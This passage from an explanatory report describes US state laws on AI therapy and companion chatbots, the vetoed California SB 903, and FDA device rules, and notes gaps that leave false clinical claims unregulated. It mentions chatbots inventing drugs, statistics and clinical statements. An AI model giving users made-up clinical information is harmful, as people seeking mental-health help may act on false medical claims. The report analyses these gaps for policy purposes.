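- responds to immediate danger
- arranges regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy

The accuracy reviews could include a count of invented drugs and statistics, but the law doesn't define accuracy or set a maximum error rate, and the company may carry out the audits itself. The word "involved" is also weak, because a company might satisfy it by having therapists rate a few replies without deciding any of the rules. A company only has to file a policy if it wants the defence.

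A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, which offer friendship or emotional support. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They require a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services and a notice that the user is talking to AI, but they don't require the chatbots' clinical statements to be true.

The rules may change quickly, although not every bill becomes law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states during the year. California's SB 903 would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, 2026), but the governor vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

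### The federal position

Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate a chatbot as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disorder. The FDA would then usually expect evidence that the chatbot is safe and effective for that purpose, which could include evidence about false statements.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative-AI mental-health devices in November 2025, when the agency had not authorised any. The committee only gives advice, so its meeting did not create a rule against invented clinical claims.

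Which rules apply to a chatbot depends largely on how the company describes it. A chatbot sold to treat depression falls within the FDA's definition of a device, while one sold for general wellbeing may not, even if users bring the same problems to both. Illinois and Nevada make similar exceptions for self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care. If a wellbeing app describes a drug that doesn't exist, the company might therefore face neither an FDA review nor these states' therapy laws.
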